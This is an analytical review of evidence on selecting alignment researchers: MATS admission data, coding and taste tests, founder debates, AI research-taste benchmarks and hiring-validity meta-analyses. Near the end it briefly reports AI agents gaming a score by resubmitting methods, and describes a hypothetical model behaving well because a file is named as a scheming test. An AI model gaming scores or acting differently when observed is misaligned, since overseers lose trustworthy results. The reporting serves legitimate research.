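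In MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 19% of the finalists with composites in the lowest tenth, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the highest tenth. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people in that sample whom mentors ranked. These figures don't support MATS's conclusion that finalists with low composites had almost no chance, or its suggestion to reject everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile.

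The weights in the composite don't seem to matter much either. MATS had set them by judgement, and in *Are the composite weights right?* it calculated which weights would best have predicted the mentors' rankings. Research skills got 57%, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15%, soft skills 5% and machine-learning engineering zero. These weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, but they were fitted to a sample with only 65 ranked applicants and might be quite different in another cohort. Weighting all five grades equally predicted the rankings as well as MATS's own formula did.

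Another reason to doubt the composite is that it did not distinguish which of Neel Nanda's trainees mentors wanted. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trains and selects candidates through his own process, but 23 of his trainees also applied through the main one, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed the composite stage (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed it (57%). The numbers are tiny, and Nanda may have done some of that ranking himself.

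MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the composite with the order in which 25 streams ranked their applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, but that spread is almost exactly what chance would produce if every stream followed the composite equally weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.15. Most of these streams ranked fewer than ten people, and a correlation between two rankings of five people can easily be −0.5 or +0.5 by luck. Mentors may well want different things in a researcher, but the spread in these correlations doesn't show that they do.

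### Taste, motivation and references

The research-taste test is one of the few attempts to measure taste directly. Applicants evaluated a research direction in a fictional scenario about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. Among the 393 finalists who took the test, its AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62.

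The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03), so the test measures something the composite doesn't. Using both raised the AUC to 0.67, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, though an improvement of that size could just about be luck. Mentors also seem to have known the test results. MATS marked 24 people as having cheated with AI tools, and mentors ranked only three of them, although the 24 had an average score as high as the best group's. Some of the test's apparent success may therefore come from mentors relying on its results. MATS did the analysis before any mentor had rated the tenth cohort's work, so the analysis can't show whether people who score well go on to choose better research questions.

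MATS tried to measure motivation in several ways. In one exercise, applicants put risks from AI in order of importance, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 4% of those in the bottom fifth. The score's AUC was 0.65. But it measures agreement with the reference list, and applicants can agree with the list without caring much about the problem. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed barely predicted whether mentors ranked them, with an AUC of 0.53, and years of involvement did only a little better, at 0.60.

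Applying again after a rejection might be a better sign of persistence. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants and 6% of new ones. MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages, but among finalists in the empirical track, mentors still ranked 26% of returning applicants and 15% of new ones, even though the two groups had nearly the same average composite. Returning applicants may have been more persistent, but they also had more time to learn, and people who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again.

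References predicted admission too. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 20% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7% of the others. This may be because the referees vouched for real skill, or because mentors trusted names they knew.

MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted, for each finalist, how many of five signals were above the median. Mentors ranked 9% of the finalists who were above the median on at most one signal, and 16 of the 24 who were above it on all five. The count predicted ranking no better than the composite alone (both had an AUC of 0.68).

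### The coding test

All of this concerns who got in. The seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts allow a more useful comparison, because mentors have rated those fellows' work. Applicants to all three took the same commercial coding test, made by a company called CodeSignal. The results come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor evaluations | Fellows in the correlation |
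|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

High scorers were much more likely to be admitted, but mentors did not rate them higher than other fellows. The three correlations average about −0.09 when weighted by the number of fellows, with a plausible range of roughly −0.23 to +0.06.

Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and selection can hide a real relationship, so coding ability may matter more for this work than it appears to. But this range restriction probably explains only a small part of the result. Judging by the AUCs, coding scores were only one influence on admission, so fellows' scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' did.

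Collider bias could matter more. Applicants who coded badly had to make up for it with other strengths to get in, which could weaken the correlation between coding and performance among fellows. Suppose that, among all applicants, coding scores correlated 0.2 with performance, and MATS's overall judgement correlated 0.45 with coding scores and 0.5 with performance. If MATS admitted the top tenth by that judgement, and all three measures were jointly normal, the correlation between coding scores and performance among fellows would be about 0.02.

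The separate ratings suggest that something like this happened. Coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of "mission alignment", or how far a fellow shared the programme's aims (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Their correlations with domain skill were close to zero (−0.06, −0.12 and +0.08). A more natural explanation than coding making people care less about AI safety, which is unlikely, is that strong coders could get in with less commitment.

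The results do rule out a strong relationship. On similar assumptions, a correlation much above 0.3 among applicants would have left a clear positive correlation among fellows. MATS therefore had good reason to recommend against using the test to choose between strong applicants. The results are weaker evidence against using it to screen out people who can barely program, since few of them would have become fellows.

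MATS changed the test. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort, describes an exercise in evaluating language model output and a research-taste test. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the evaluation exercise, apparently near the bottom of the range. They applied to nine streams and were rejected by eight, but the one run by OpenAI's safety team accepted them.

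### How much the whole application predicted

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used a regression on all the application features together to find the combination that best fit mentors' ratings. The features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts.

With so few people, these figures are too high. A regression can always use accidents of the sample to improve its fit, so R² rises even when someone adds worthless predictors. With k worthless predictors and n people, R² will on average be:

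k / (n − 1)

For nine predictors and 67 people, that is 9/66, or 14%. The usual correction is:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Reported R² | Average R² from noise alone | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In the seventh cohort, the application was no more predictive than noise. The eighth cohort's result is too strong to plausibly be due to chance, while a result at least as strong as the ninth's would occur by chance about one time in ten. MATS states that application features explain less than 25% of the variance, which contradicts its own table but is about right after the correction.

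The seventh cohort's data had only coding scores, education and counts of skills. The eighth and ninth also had four grades from human reviewers, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, MATS tested these four grades on their own. They explained 16% of the variance among 86 fellows in the eighth cohort and 18% among 59 in the ninth, or about 12% in each after adjustment.

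This is the best evidence in the records that anything in an application predicts performance, because the result held in two cohorts. An R² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The correlation might be somewhat lower in a new cohort, because the regression weights were fitted to these fellows. But it could well be higher among all applicants, because MATS had already rejected most of those whom reviewers graded poorly.

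MATS also had a language model sort each fellow's skills into those they were familiar with, had applied, or were expert in. The number of skills at each level explained only 5% and 6% of the variance, little more than noise would. This suggests that a long list of skills is a poor substitute for a person's judgement of an applicant's past research. It isn't a fair test of the tenth cohort's composite, which used much richer grades.

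MATS considers publication record the most consistent single signal, partly because it seemed to predict whether fellows published after the programme, but that part of the evidence is weak. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts, but with 21 to 87 fellows and five to nine predictors, noise alone would give AUCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Recent fellows had also had little time to publish. Only 14% of the ninth cohort had published about six months after the programme, while the rate for most earlier groups was between 50% and 90%. The case for asking about publications therefore depends on their part in the reviewers' grades.

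References were much less useful for predicting how well fellows did once they started work. In the ninth cohort, the only one with the necessary data, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fellows with an academic referee in machine learning scored 0.49 points lower, even though applicants with such referees were more likely to be ranked in the tenth cohort. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* made seven such comparisons, so one difference as large as 0.49 wouldn't be surprising by chance. Knowing that a fellow had an AI safety referee didn't improve predictions of mentors' ratings beyond those based on the reviewers' four grades.

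### A test from outside MATS

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the tenth cohort's streams and set their own five-hour research-engineering exercise. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* used the exercise as an independent check on the composite. Among the 87 people who completed it, the correlation between the composite and exercise scores was 0.05 (plausible range −0.17 to +0.26). The correlation with exercise scores was 0.15 for CodeSignal scores and −0.17 for the mathematics grade.

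MATS describes this exercise as its cleanest outside check, but it can rule out very little. All 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so their composite scores were probably similar. If those scores varied only 40% as much as the scores of all applicants, the plausible range would allow a correlation of up to about 0.56 in the whole pool. The exercise is also another selection test, so, like the composite, it still needs to be checked against the research people go on to do.

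### What mentors' ratings measure

The quality of the outcome measure limits how accurate any predictor can be. Mentors scored each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying dimension accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. If the scores were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. A typical pair of scores has a correlation of around 0.5.

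This may be a halo effect, or good fellows may have been better at everything. Either way, the ratings can't show much about whether, say, coding ability helps with execution while motivation helps with something else. They do measure more than one thing, though. A second dimension accounts for another 21% to 23%, more than MATS's commentary suggests. Coding scores also correlate differently with domain skill than with mission alignment, which points to a real distinction too.

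Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' grades for these plans agree poorly with mentors' ratings of the fellows. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlations between the two were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. The grades did not help predict publications either. Perhaps a good plan does not indicate good execution, or perhaps one or both sets of scores are mostly noise. The four grades that reviewers gave before the programme predicted mentors' ratings better than the research plan grades did.

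Noise in mentors' ratings makes the modest R² figures look less discouraging. If half of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between fellows, and the rest comes from differences in mentors' strictness and other noise, even a perfect predictor would explain only 50% of the variance. Reviewers' grades that explain 12% would then account for about a quarter of the real differences.

Ratings also may not reliably show whether selection is improving. The average rating was 7.2 out of 10 in the sixth cohort, 7.3 in the seventh, 7.2 in the eighth and 7.5 in the ninth. MATS sees no clear improvement in these figures, but *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the share of fellows who averaged at least 8 rose from 25% in the eighth cohort to 40% in the ninth, by which time MATS had begun to centralise its review. Chance would not usually produce so large a rise,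 but differences between the two cohorts' mentors could explain it. And if mentors judge fellows against one another, the average would stay flat even if selection improved.

### What alumni think helped them

In a 2025 survey by MATS, the benefit alumni mentioned most often was better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS's written summary mistakenly puts connections and résumés ahead of skill. But the three career benefits together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill, so alumni don't think of MATS mainly as a place to learn.

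In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a 46% response rate. Of these, 49% said MATS had helped their job applications by improving their skills, and 38% said it had helped by giving them credentials that employers could recognise. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value for 72%, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. Alumni got least from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience, which fits the evidence that busy, famous supervisors are not always the best.

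Even alumni who answer honestly can't know how their careers would have gone without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. In a reply, MATS said it was working on an updated analysis of its impact. MATS reported a total of 631 alumni in August 2026, but until someone makes that comparison, we can't tell how much of their success the programme caused.

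### Which views the records support

The records give some support to the view that training matters. Reviewers' four grades for what applicants had already done predicted mentors' ratings, while counts of applicants' skills barely did. But the grades also covered independence and motivation, so the result may partly support the view that temperament matters.

Most of the variance remains unexplained even in the best cohort. People who stress chance can cite this, but some of that variance may reflect how well each project suited the fellow.

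The view that mentors matter most is largely untested. Fellows with better mentors may have learned more, but mentors rated their own fellows, and a demanding mentor might give lower scores to people who had improved the most. A fair test would need the same outside judges to assess fellows from many streams, preferably after they had left the program.

The MATS records hardly test the ability view. CodeSignal measures one practical skill, and the composite's mathematics grade reflects what applicants included in their applications. Neither is much like the difficult reasoning tests that SMPY gave to 13-year-olds. MATS now gives applicants a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. If it keeps the scores and admits some people who did badly on the test but well on everything else, it could eventually check whether reasoning ability predicts contributions to research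 in its own field. It would have to allow for those people having been admitted because of their other strengths.

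## Does evidence from other sciences carry over to alignment?

Mentor ratings in the MATS records cover only about 200 fellows, and most other evidence on what predicts good research comes from mathematicians, physicists, biologists and engineers. How far that evidence applies depends on how closely alignment research resembles their work.

### Why alignment might be different

The most important difference is probably feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment with research that makes AI more capable. Someone who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it, test it and soon learn whether the training worked. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance. They therefore study substitutes, such as the model's honesty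 in a test or a method's success on a weaker model. They have to judge how much these substitutes reveal about how the powerful system would behave, and people may be systematically bad at such judgements.

Established sciences have also made large mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake of that size only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

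Weak feedback also makes the older studies harder to apply to alignment, because most of their outcome measures depend on other scientists' opinions. Citations, prizes and tenure tend to go to people with correct ideas eventually if experiments keep exposing wrong ones. Without such experiments, they may go mostly to people whose ideas their colleagues like, and a test that predicts citations would identify those people.

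Alignment is also young and has no agreed methods. Mathematicians can become eminent by solving problems that everyone already considers important, but an alignment researcher may contribute more by noticing a problem that nobody is working on. Being fast at an established method might not help with that. The argument for exceptional minds includes a similar point about people who are brilliant at well-defined problems. But nobody has tested whether fast experimenters are worse than others at spotting neglected problems.

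### Why much of the evidence may still apply

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research, though not all, is comparable to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad, or at least a better one than in philosophy.

Evidence from other sciences probably carries over to most of the alignment work newcomers do. About three-quarters of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 chose its empirical track. A fellow who trains a model to resist manipulative prompts can measure within days whether it resists them better. Most of the skills involved, such as writing code and ruling out other explanations, are the same as elsewhere in machine learning, so the evidence should apply about as well as it does to any other new branch of the field.

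Even simple experiments involve judgement, though. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and behave well because of it, which would make the result worthless even if the code ran perfectly.

The evidence therefore seems to carry over well to running experiments and less well to deciding what they show. It may also carry over better for some predictors than for others. SMPY's early test scores were linked to achievements as different as patents and literary publications. Ability therefore probably helps in a new field too, though nobody knows how much. The case for mentors is weaker, because good mentors in other sciences learned their taste from feedback that alignment often lacks.

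### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about the people they needed. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* sorts researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** start new lines of work by linking theory to experiments. The examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris.
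- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Ethan Perez is the main example, and Neel Nanda and Chris Olah are others.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but contribute most by managing projects and supporting other people.

Many people fit more than one type, especially once they have experience. The table shows what employers and funders wanted.

| Where the researcher would work | Most wanted | Next |
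|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to work through it. Most small organisations already had a Connector, usually the founder, and needed help carrying out that person's ideas. One interviewee complained that many "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. MATS decided to favour Iterators in its selection, partly because they are easier to identify and train.

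These interviews show what employers would pay for, which may not be what the field most needs. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS accepted that it had said little about who should found new organisations.

The advice on recognising each type is also mostly untested. MATS suggested that the faster of two people with the same coding test score is the stronger Iterator. In its later records, which don't cover speed, fellows' coding scores did not predict their mentors' ratings. For Connectors, a few interviewees trusted intelligence or coding tests, but the most common advice was to have several experts talk with the person over a period of weeks. That would take a lot of the experts' time, and nobody has checked whether it works.

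Several of the hiring managers interviewed had noticed that people with vision and taste tended to be bad at compromise. This could be collider bias, if organisations hire people who are either visionary or easy to work with.

### The dispute over founders

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers and writers too much status and people who build organisations too little. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he builds organisations himself.

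Kidd's main argument is that the field is growing too slowly. The number of people applying to be MATS mentors was rising by 50% a year, and the number applying to be fellows was rising even faster, but the number working in safety research was rising by only 25% a year. At that rate the field would be about six times its present size after eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times as large by then, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. A founder who creates jobs for 20 researchers could add far more than one extra researcher would. Kidd also thinks that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI seldom start companies, so a field that selects for worry will be short of founders.

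A critic with long experience of assessing grant applications agreed that more people should start organisations, but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. The critic argued that the field doesn't need new organisations to grow, because large AI companies can already absorb a lot of talent. The critic also argued that a safety organisation can survive for years while working on the wrong problem, whereas a bad start-up eventually runs out of customers, and therefore wanted founders who understand the problem deeply and have shown it in public writing. Kidd's own examples partly support this, since many of the successful founders he names work in research-heavy roles.

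They disagreed most sharply about whether MATS fellows were getting better. Kidd said standards had risen with every programme. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and the share of would-be mentors it accepted had fallen from 100% to 27%. The critic thought the typical fellow had obviously become worse, and said about half could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd thought this was wrong, but neither of them had counted how many fellows could explain it.

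A falling acceptance rate means better fellows only if selectors are measuring the right things. The critic worried that as places become more valuable, more applicants learn to look like what selectors want. Kidd answered that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently risen. But in MATS's later analysis, the average mentor rating barely changed across the last three cohorts to finish before he wrote. The same records slightly support the critic's worry, because fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for sharing the programme's aims, though the records don't show that fellows in general have come to care less about those aims.

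Some of the disagreement is about what a fellowship is for. Kidd accepted that Connectors probably made up a smaller share of each cohort than before, though he believed their number had grown because the cohorts were larger. He was glad that fellows spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. One mentor in the discussion had instead chosen fellows who would happily spend the whole programme thinking, because the usual incentives favour projects that look good to an employer.

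According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Most of the programmes aim to produce researchers. With so many researchers coming, one more good founder or independent thinker may well be worth more than one more good experimenter. But selectors can use this only if they can recognise such people early, and MATS's interviewees thought Connectors were very hard to recognise early.

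### When AI runs the experiments

AI is also taking over much of what Iterators do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI systems also prove hard mathematical results, so the skill at solving well-stated problems that the Mathematical Olympiad measures may become less scarce.

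One common conclusion is that technical skill will become abundant, while research taste and the ability to supervise AI will become scarce. Anthropic describes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends as human strengths "for now". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd discusses why demand for Iterators is starting to change as coding agents make the engineering easier. David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, goes further and would largely stop hiring people for work that AI now does. He would instead look for people who are good at directing AI, perhaps including managers who have thought hard about how to organise groups of people.

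This could make it harder for newcomers to start. When MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it concluded that organisations lacked senior people to supervise junior ones, and that automation was raising the standard people had to meet. Many researchers developed their taste by running experiments themselves. Newcomers who leave experiments to AI may lose that practice, or may learn faster because they can try ten ideas in the time one used to take. No one seems to have measured which is more common.

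### Will AI have taste too?

Others expect AI to acquire taste as it acquired other skills, and the best evidence for this comes from experiments with quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated taste from coding by having the model under test only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight machine-learning tasks under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

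By this measure, the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by the quality of their final results, it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problems and deliberately chose tasks where success was easy to check, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose what to work on.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a similar test on alignment itself. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, saw the score and then proposed another. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents beat the best human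 idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted one. This took them about six hours on average.

The contest was uneven because people submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More attempts make a better best result likely, as they do for scientists who publish more papers. Another comparison gives more reason to doubt that human taste will stay valuable. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. But people had still decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

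The evidence on open-ended judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models are improving, but the test only included human choices that had turned out badly, so it doesn't show that models generally have better judgement than researchers.

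*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which research would have more impact, and its judgements carried over to later papers and unfamiliar fields. A second model learned from the first to propose ideas with more potential. In alignment, this method could train an AI to repeat the field's mistakes. A judge trained on citations would probably have rated Cammarata's early work on circuits highly, although he has since changed his mind about it.

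In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between AI research proposals and human papers when models had no score to guide them. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers people published in 2026. Human papers share few specific ideas with one another, and the AI proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched each other. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches.

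When experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, they rated the AI proposals lower, especially for their chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, although an unusual proposal could still be better than anything people have published. At least three of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small and inexpensive, so the best models might do considerably better. Good proposals also may not produce good results. *rTaste* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-generated ideas lost their advantage over human ones once researchers carried them out.

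Together, these studies suggest that AI will match human taste first in the parts of alignment where feedback is quick. Those parts also most resemble other sciences, so the older evidence about researchers may apply best to the work that people will stop doing first.

### Supervision and institutions

Most of what remains is judgement that feedback doesn't correct, and AI could make some of it harder. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers train AI on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Different copies of a model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

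Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Their monitoring caught these cases, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating, and it could take a suspicious person to notice a subtler fault. The security mindset may therefore become more valuable.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers hold alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutions that can do the research and use it. Much of this debate assumes otherwise. Some forecasters expect alignment research to speed up as AI improves, with most of the work happening in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

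Chen and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of this view, since cleverer agents can clearly speed up work on faults people already know how to measure. The view is more convincing for other parts of the job, such as deciding which faults matter and whether a company should delay a release. If the position paper is right, the field needs more of the people Kidd calls founders and Amplifiers. The best long-term evidence about them may be SMPY's study of graduate students, in which the students who later became leaders included senior managers as well as researchers.

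## How well tests, interviews and work samples predict performance

Founders and managers work in every industry, so studies of hiring outside science can inform how to choose them. Psychologists have studied hiring for more than a century, usually by checking whether a test or interview predicts the ratings that supervisors later give. Their results also matter for choosing researchers, because MATS and other selectors use much the same tools.

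### Two rankings of the same methods

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. Tests of general ability predicted performance as well as structured interviews did, and slightly less well than work samples. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared those figures with their own estimates, first published in 2022, which were mostly lower. The last column of the table gives a low-end figure for each method, and validity should fall below it in only about one setting in ten.

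| Method | Validity (1998) | Validity (2022) | Low end (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biodata (scored answers about past experiences) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
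| Assessment centre (a series of simulated tasks) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

On the newer figures, ability explains about 10% of the variance in job performance instead of 26%, and structured interviews explain 18%. In most of the methods that predict performance best, people do something close to the job or describe having done it. The estimated correlation between assessment centre results and performance was later raised to 0.33, because employers use these centres mainly for managers, whose performance ratings are especially noisy. Years of experience predict almost none of the differences in performance, as Ericsson would expect of people who do a job without deliberately practising it.

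Structured interviews did well in both lists, so the case for them doesn't depend on who is right about ability. But their validity ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across most settings. Some of that variation probably comes from how carefully employers design the interviews, so an organisation that writes vague questions may get below-average validity.

### The dispute about ability

Most of the fall in the figure for ability comes from a disagreement about range restriction. Researchers can reverse its effect by rearranging the range restriction formula, if they know how much hiring has narrowed the spread of scores:

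r = r′ / √(u² + r′²(1 − u²))

Here r′ is the correlation among employees, r is the estimate for all applicants, and u is the employees' spread of scores divided by the applicants' spread. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.30. If u is 0.7, the estimate for applicants is 0.41, but if u is 0.9, it is only 0.33. (This formula applies when the employer selects on the test itself. Selection on something related to the test needs a different one, but the result still depends on u.)

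Some studies test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. About 80% of studies instead test existing employees, and these rarely have data on the original applicants. Earlier reviews tended to take u (the spread of scores among those hired, divided by the spread among all applicants) from the first kind of study and apply it to both. Sackett and colleagues argue that this overestimated how well scores predict performance, because existing employees were usually hired on some basis other than the test, so their scores should be nearly as spread out as the applicants' were. Without good evidence about u, Sackett and colleagues would rather make no correction than a large one.

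Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that u averages in the 0.70s for ability tests. They also cite older reviews that found similar raw correlations in both kinds of study, which would be surprising if range restriction were severe in only one of them. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, another reply, points out that employers commonly use ability tests in hiring, so many existing employees may have got their jobs partly through one.

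Much of the older evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, describe it as a career guidance tool that American unemployment offices used to refer people to employers. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, note that its manual reports the spread of scores in every study, and they accuse Sackett's team of replacing real data with an assumption. Sackett's team had considered the resulting values of u, a measure of range restriction, implausible. The team calculates that range restriction would matter much among existing employees only if the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer had hired no more than about a tenth of applicants.

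The critics are right that making no correction is also an assumption, and it probably makes the estimate somewhat too low. They are also right that the kind of job matters. In the Aptitude Test Battery data, the raw correlation between ability and performance was 0.32 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.13 for unskilled ones. Ones and Viswesvaran's preferred corrections raise these to 0.74 and 0.39. So even someone who rejects the corrections should expect ability to matter more in research than in the average job.

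Newer data support the lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. Sackett co-wrote an earlier version of the paper, so it isn't independent support for his work, and the analysis again did not correct studies of existing employees for range restriction.

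Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, also found a steep fall when they compared 649 results from four periods. They attribute it to more people having degrees, which employers use as a rough substitute for ability tests, so the applicants for any one job have become more alike in ability. If they are right, ability may matter as much as ever, but much of the selection for it happens before anyone applies. When nearly all of a fellowship's applicants have degrees, an ability test will probably distinguish between them less well than the older figures suggest.

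In August 2025, Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answered critics who thought the new ranking compared unlike things. One objection was that only some of its figures are corrected for range restriction. Another was that ability is a trait, while an interview is a method that can itself measure ability. A month later, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran coauthored *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025).

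Employers usually combine methods, and how much an ability test adds to the combination depends on which figures are used. Sackett's team considered a combination of six methods, including ability tests and structured interviews. Leaving out the ability test would reduce the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the newer ones. American employers have a further reason to consider leaving it out, because ability tests show the largest gap in average scores between Black and White people of any method in the ranking.

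These figures don't test the argument for exceptional minds, because supervisors' ratings have a maximum score and the studies cover ordinary jobs in which almost nobody makes a discovery. Ability also strongly predicts how well people learn in training, which may matter more for a ten-week fellowship than for a permanent job. However, nobody has yet rechecked the older training estimates for the same possible error.

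### What the GRE predicts

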